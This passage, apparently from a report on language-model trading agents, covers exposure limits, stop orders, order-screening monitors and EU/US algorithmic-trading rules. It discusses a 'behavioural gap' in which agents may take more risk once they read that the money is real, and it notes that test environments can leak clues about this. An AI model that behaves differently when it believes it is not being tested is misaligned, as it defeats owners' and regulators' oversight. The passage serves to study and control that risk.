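Limits in the harness or at the broker apply regardless of what the agent believes about its account. They cap the losses that the behavioural gap can cause, but don't remove the gap. The harness in *Prediction Arena* limited each market to 15% of an account and checked before each trade that the account could cover the trade and its fees. Agents could not borrow or move money between accounts. After every cycle, the software compared each account's records with the exchange's so that balance errors would not carry over from one decision to the next.

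Limits on single orders are easy to get around. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), recommends that firms check the running total when software splits a large order into smaller ones. A language model could accidentally exceed an owner's limit by adding to a position on ten successive turns, even if each order is within the limit. ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which raise an alert when an order comes close to a limit. Soft blocks are useful in a trial because they show how often the agent approaches the limit.

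Stop orders are the best-studied limit for language-model agents. Barton and colleagues calculated what 6,400 closed positions on DXAP would have earned if each had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result would have been 39 basis points better (interval 21.3 to 56.5). About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Without those, the average improvement was 16.6 basis points.

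This calculation is counterfactual, because no agent traded under the rule. An agent whose position had closed early would have had cash to trade again, and might have traded badly. Most of the fills were simulated, without slippage, while real stop orders can fill well past their trigger price in a fast-moving market. However, the simulator liquidated positions too late, so stop orders might prevent more liquidations on the real exchange than they did in the calculation. Barton and colleagues tried 16 exit rules, and 11 gave a reliable improvement, but none of the 16 made the agents profitable.

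Asking the agent to think about the risk of liquidation seems to work less well. Some of DXAP's prompts required agents to calculate how far the price could fall before liquidation and to state that distance before opening a position. Barton and colleagues found that agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and that 5.8% of these positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. This is only a correlation, since agents with aggressive strategies may have stated the distance more often and would have been liquidated more often anyway. Barton and colleagues interpret the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. Agents that stated the distance chose positions of the same size as agents that did not, which is better evidence that stating it failed to restrain them.

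Protective orders can also fail for technical reasons. In one 48-hour period on DXAP, 24 of 35 new positions had no stop or target order because the platform had reached a quota and did not try again. Barton and colleagues propose a single instruction that either opens a position with its protective orders or does nothing. They also propose that the order tool set leverage based on recent volatility, instead of letting the model choose it. To keep the typical hourly gain or loss constant, such a tool would make a position in the most volatile band of their data about 82% smaller than one in the calmest.

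An owner could also screen orders after the agent writes them. In a provisional result, a small model that read the agent's input and order flagged a tenth of the positions. These included 71 of the 205 that ended in liquidation, compared with 57 for a method that used only figures such as leverage and volatility. Almost nine out of ten flagged positions were not liquidated, so an owner who blocked every flagged order would lose many ordinary trades.

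### What the rules require

Financial regulators already require some of these measures from professional firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU. A firm must test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment or update. The tests must ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also check that the algorithm interacts properly with the trading venue's order-matching system.

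Most of this testing must take place in an environment separate from the one used for real trading. A separate environment can easily give an agent clues about whether its account is real, but these articles don't prevent a firm from showing the agent the same input in both. The regulation also requires firms to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of venues. These duties generally don't apply to a private person who runs an agent through a broker.

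The main change in 2026 was ESMA's non-binding guidance in February. In it, ESMA acknowledges that neither the regulation nor MiFID II, the EU financial markets law behind it, specifically addresses AI. ESMA advises firms to consider testing again after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. A new version of the language model behind an agent would probably count as such a change. ESMA also notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

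American rules on hypothetical results concern what a firm tells customers. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Rule 4.41 covers advertising by people who run futures funds or advise on futures trading, even if they are exempt from registration. The text in the Federal Register (2007) requires any simulated results to appear next to a warning that nobody executed the trades, that the results may not reflect market factors such as a lack of liquidity, and that simulated trading programs benefit from hindsight. A warning on a document's cover page is not enough if the results are on another page.

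A firm may instead use a statement written by the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. This statement is more relevant to the behavioural gap because it warns that hypothetical trading involves no financial risk and that the ability to withstand losses can affect real results (NFA, 2019). The warning is about human traders. An agent might also abandon its strategy after reading about a loss, but it could do so on a paper account too.

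Investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to follow a separate marketing rule since November 2022. They may advertise hypothetical performance only in certain circumstances, as Troutman Pepper's *The SEC's New Marketing Rule* explains. Most enforcement actions under the rule have involved such performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*, so an adviser that advertises an agent's paper record should take care. Allensworth, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule*, describe two answers that the SEC's staff added in January 2026. One covers the fees an adviser deducts when it presents net returns, and the other covers when a self-regulatory body's order bars an adviser from paying someone for an endorsement.

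None of these provisions addresses what an algorithm is told or believes about its account. The EU's ban on unintended behaviour could arguably cover an agent that takes more risk once it reads that the money is real. But a firm could run all the tests described here without comparing the agent's decisions when the money is labelled paper with its decisions when the money is labelled real.
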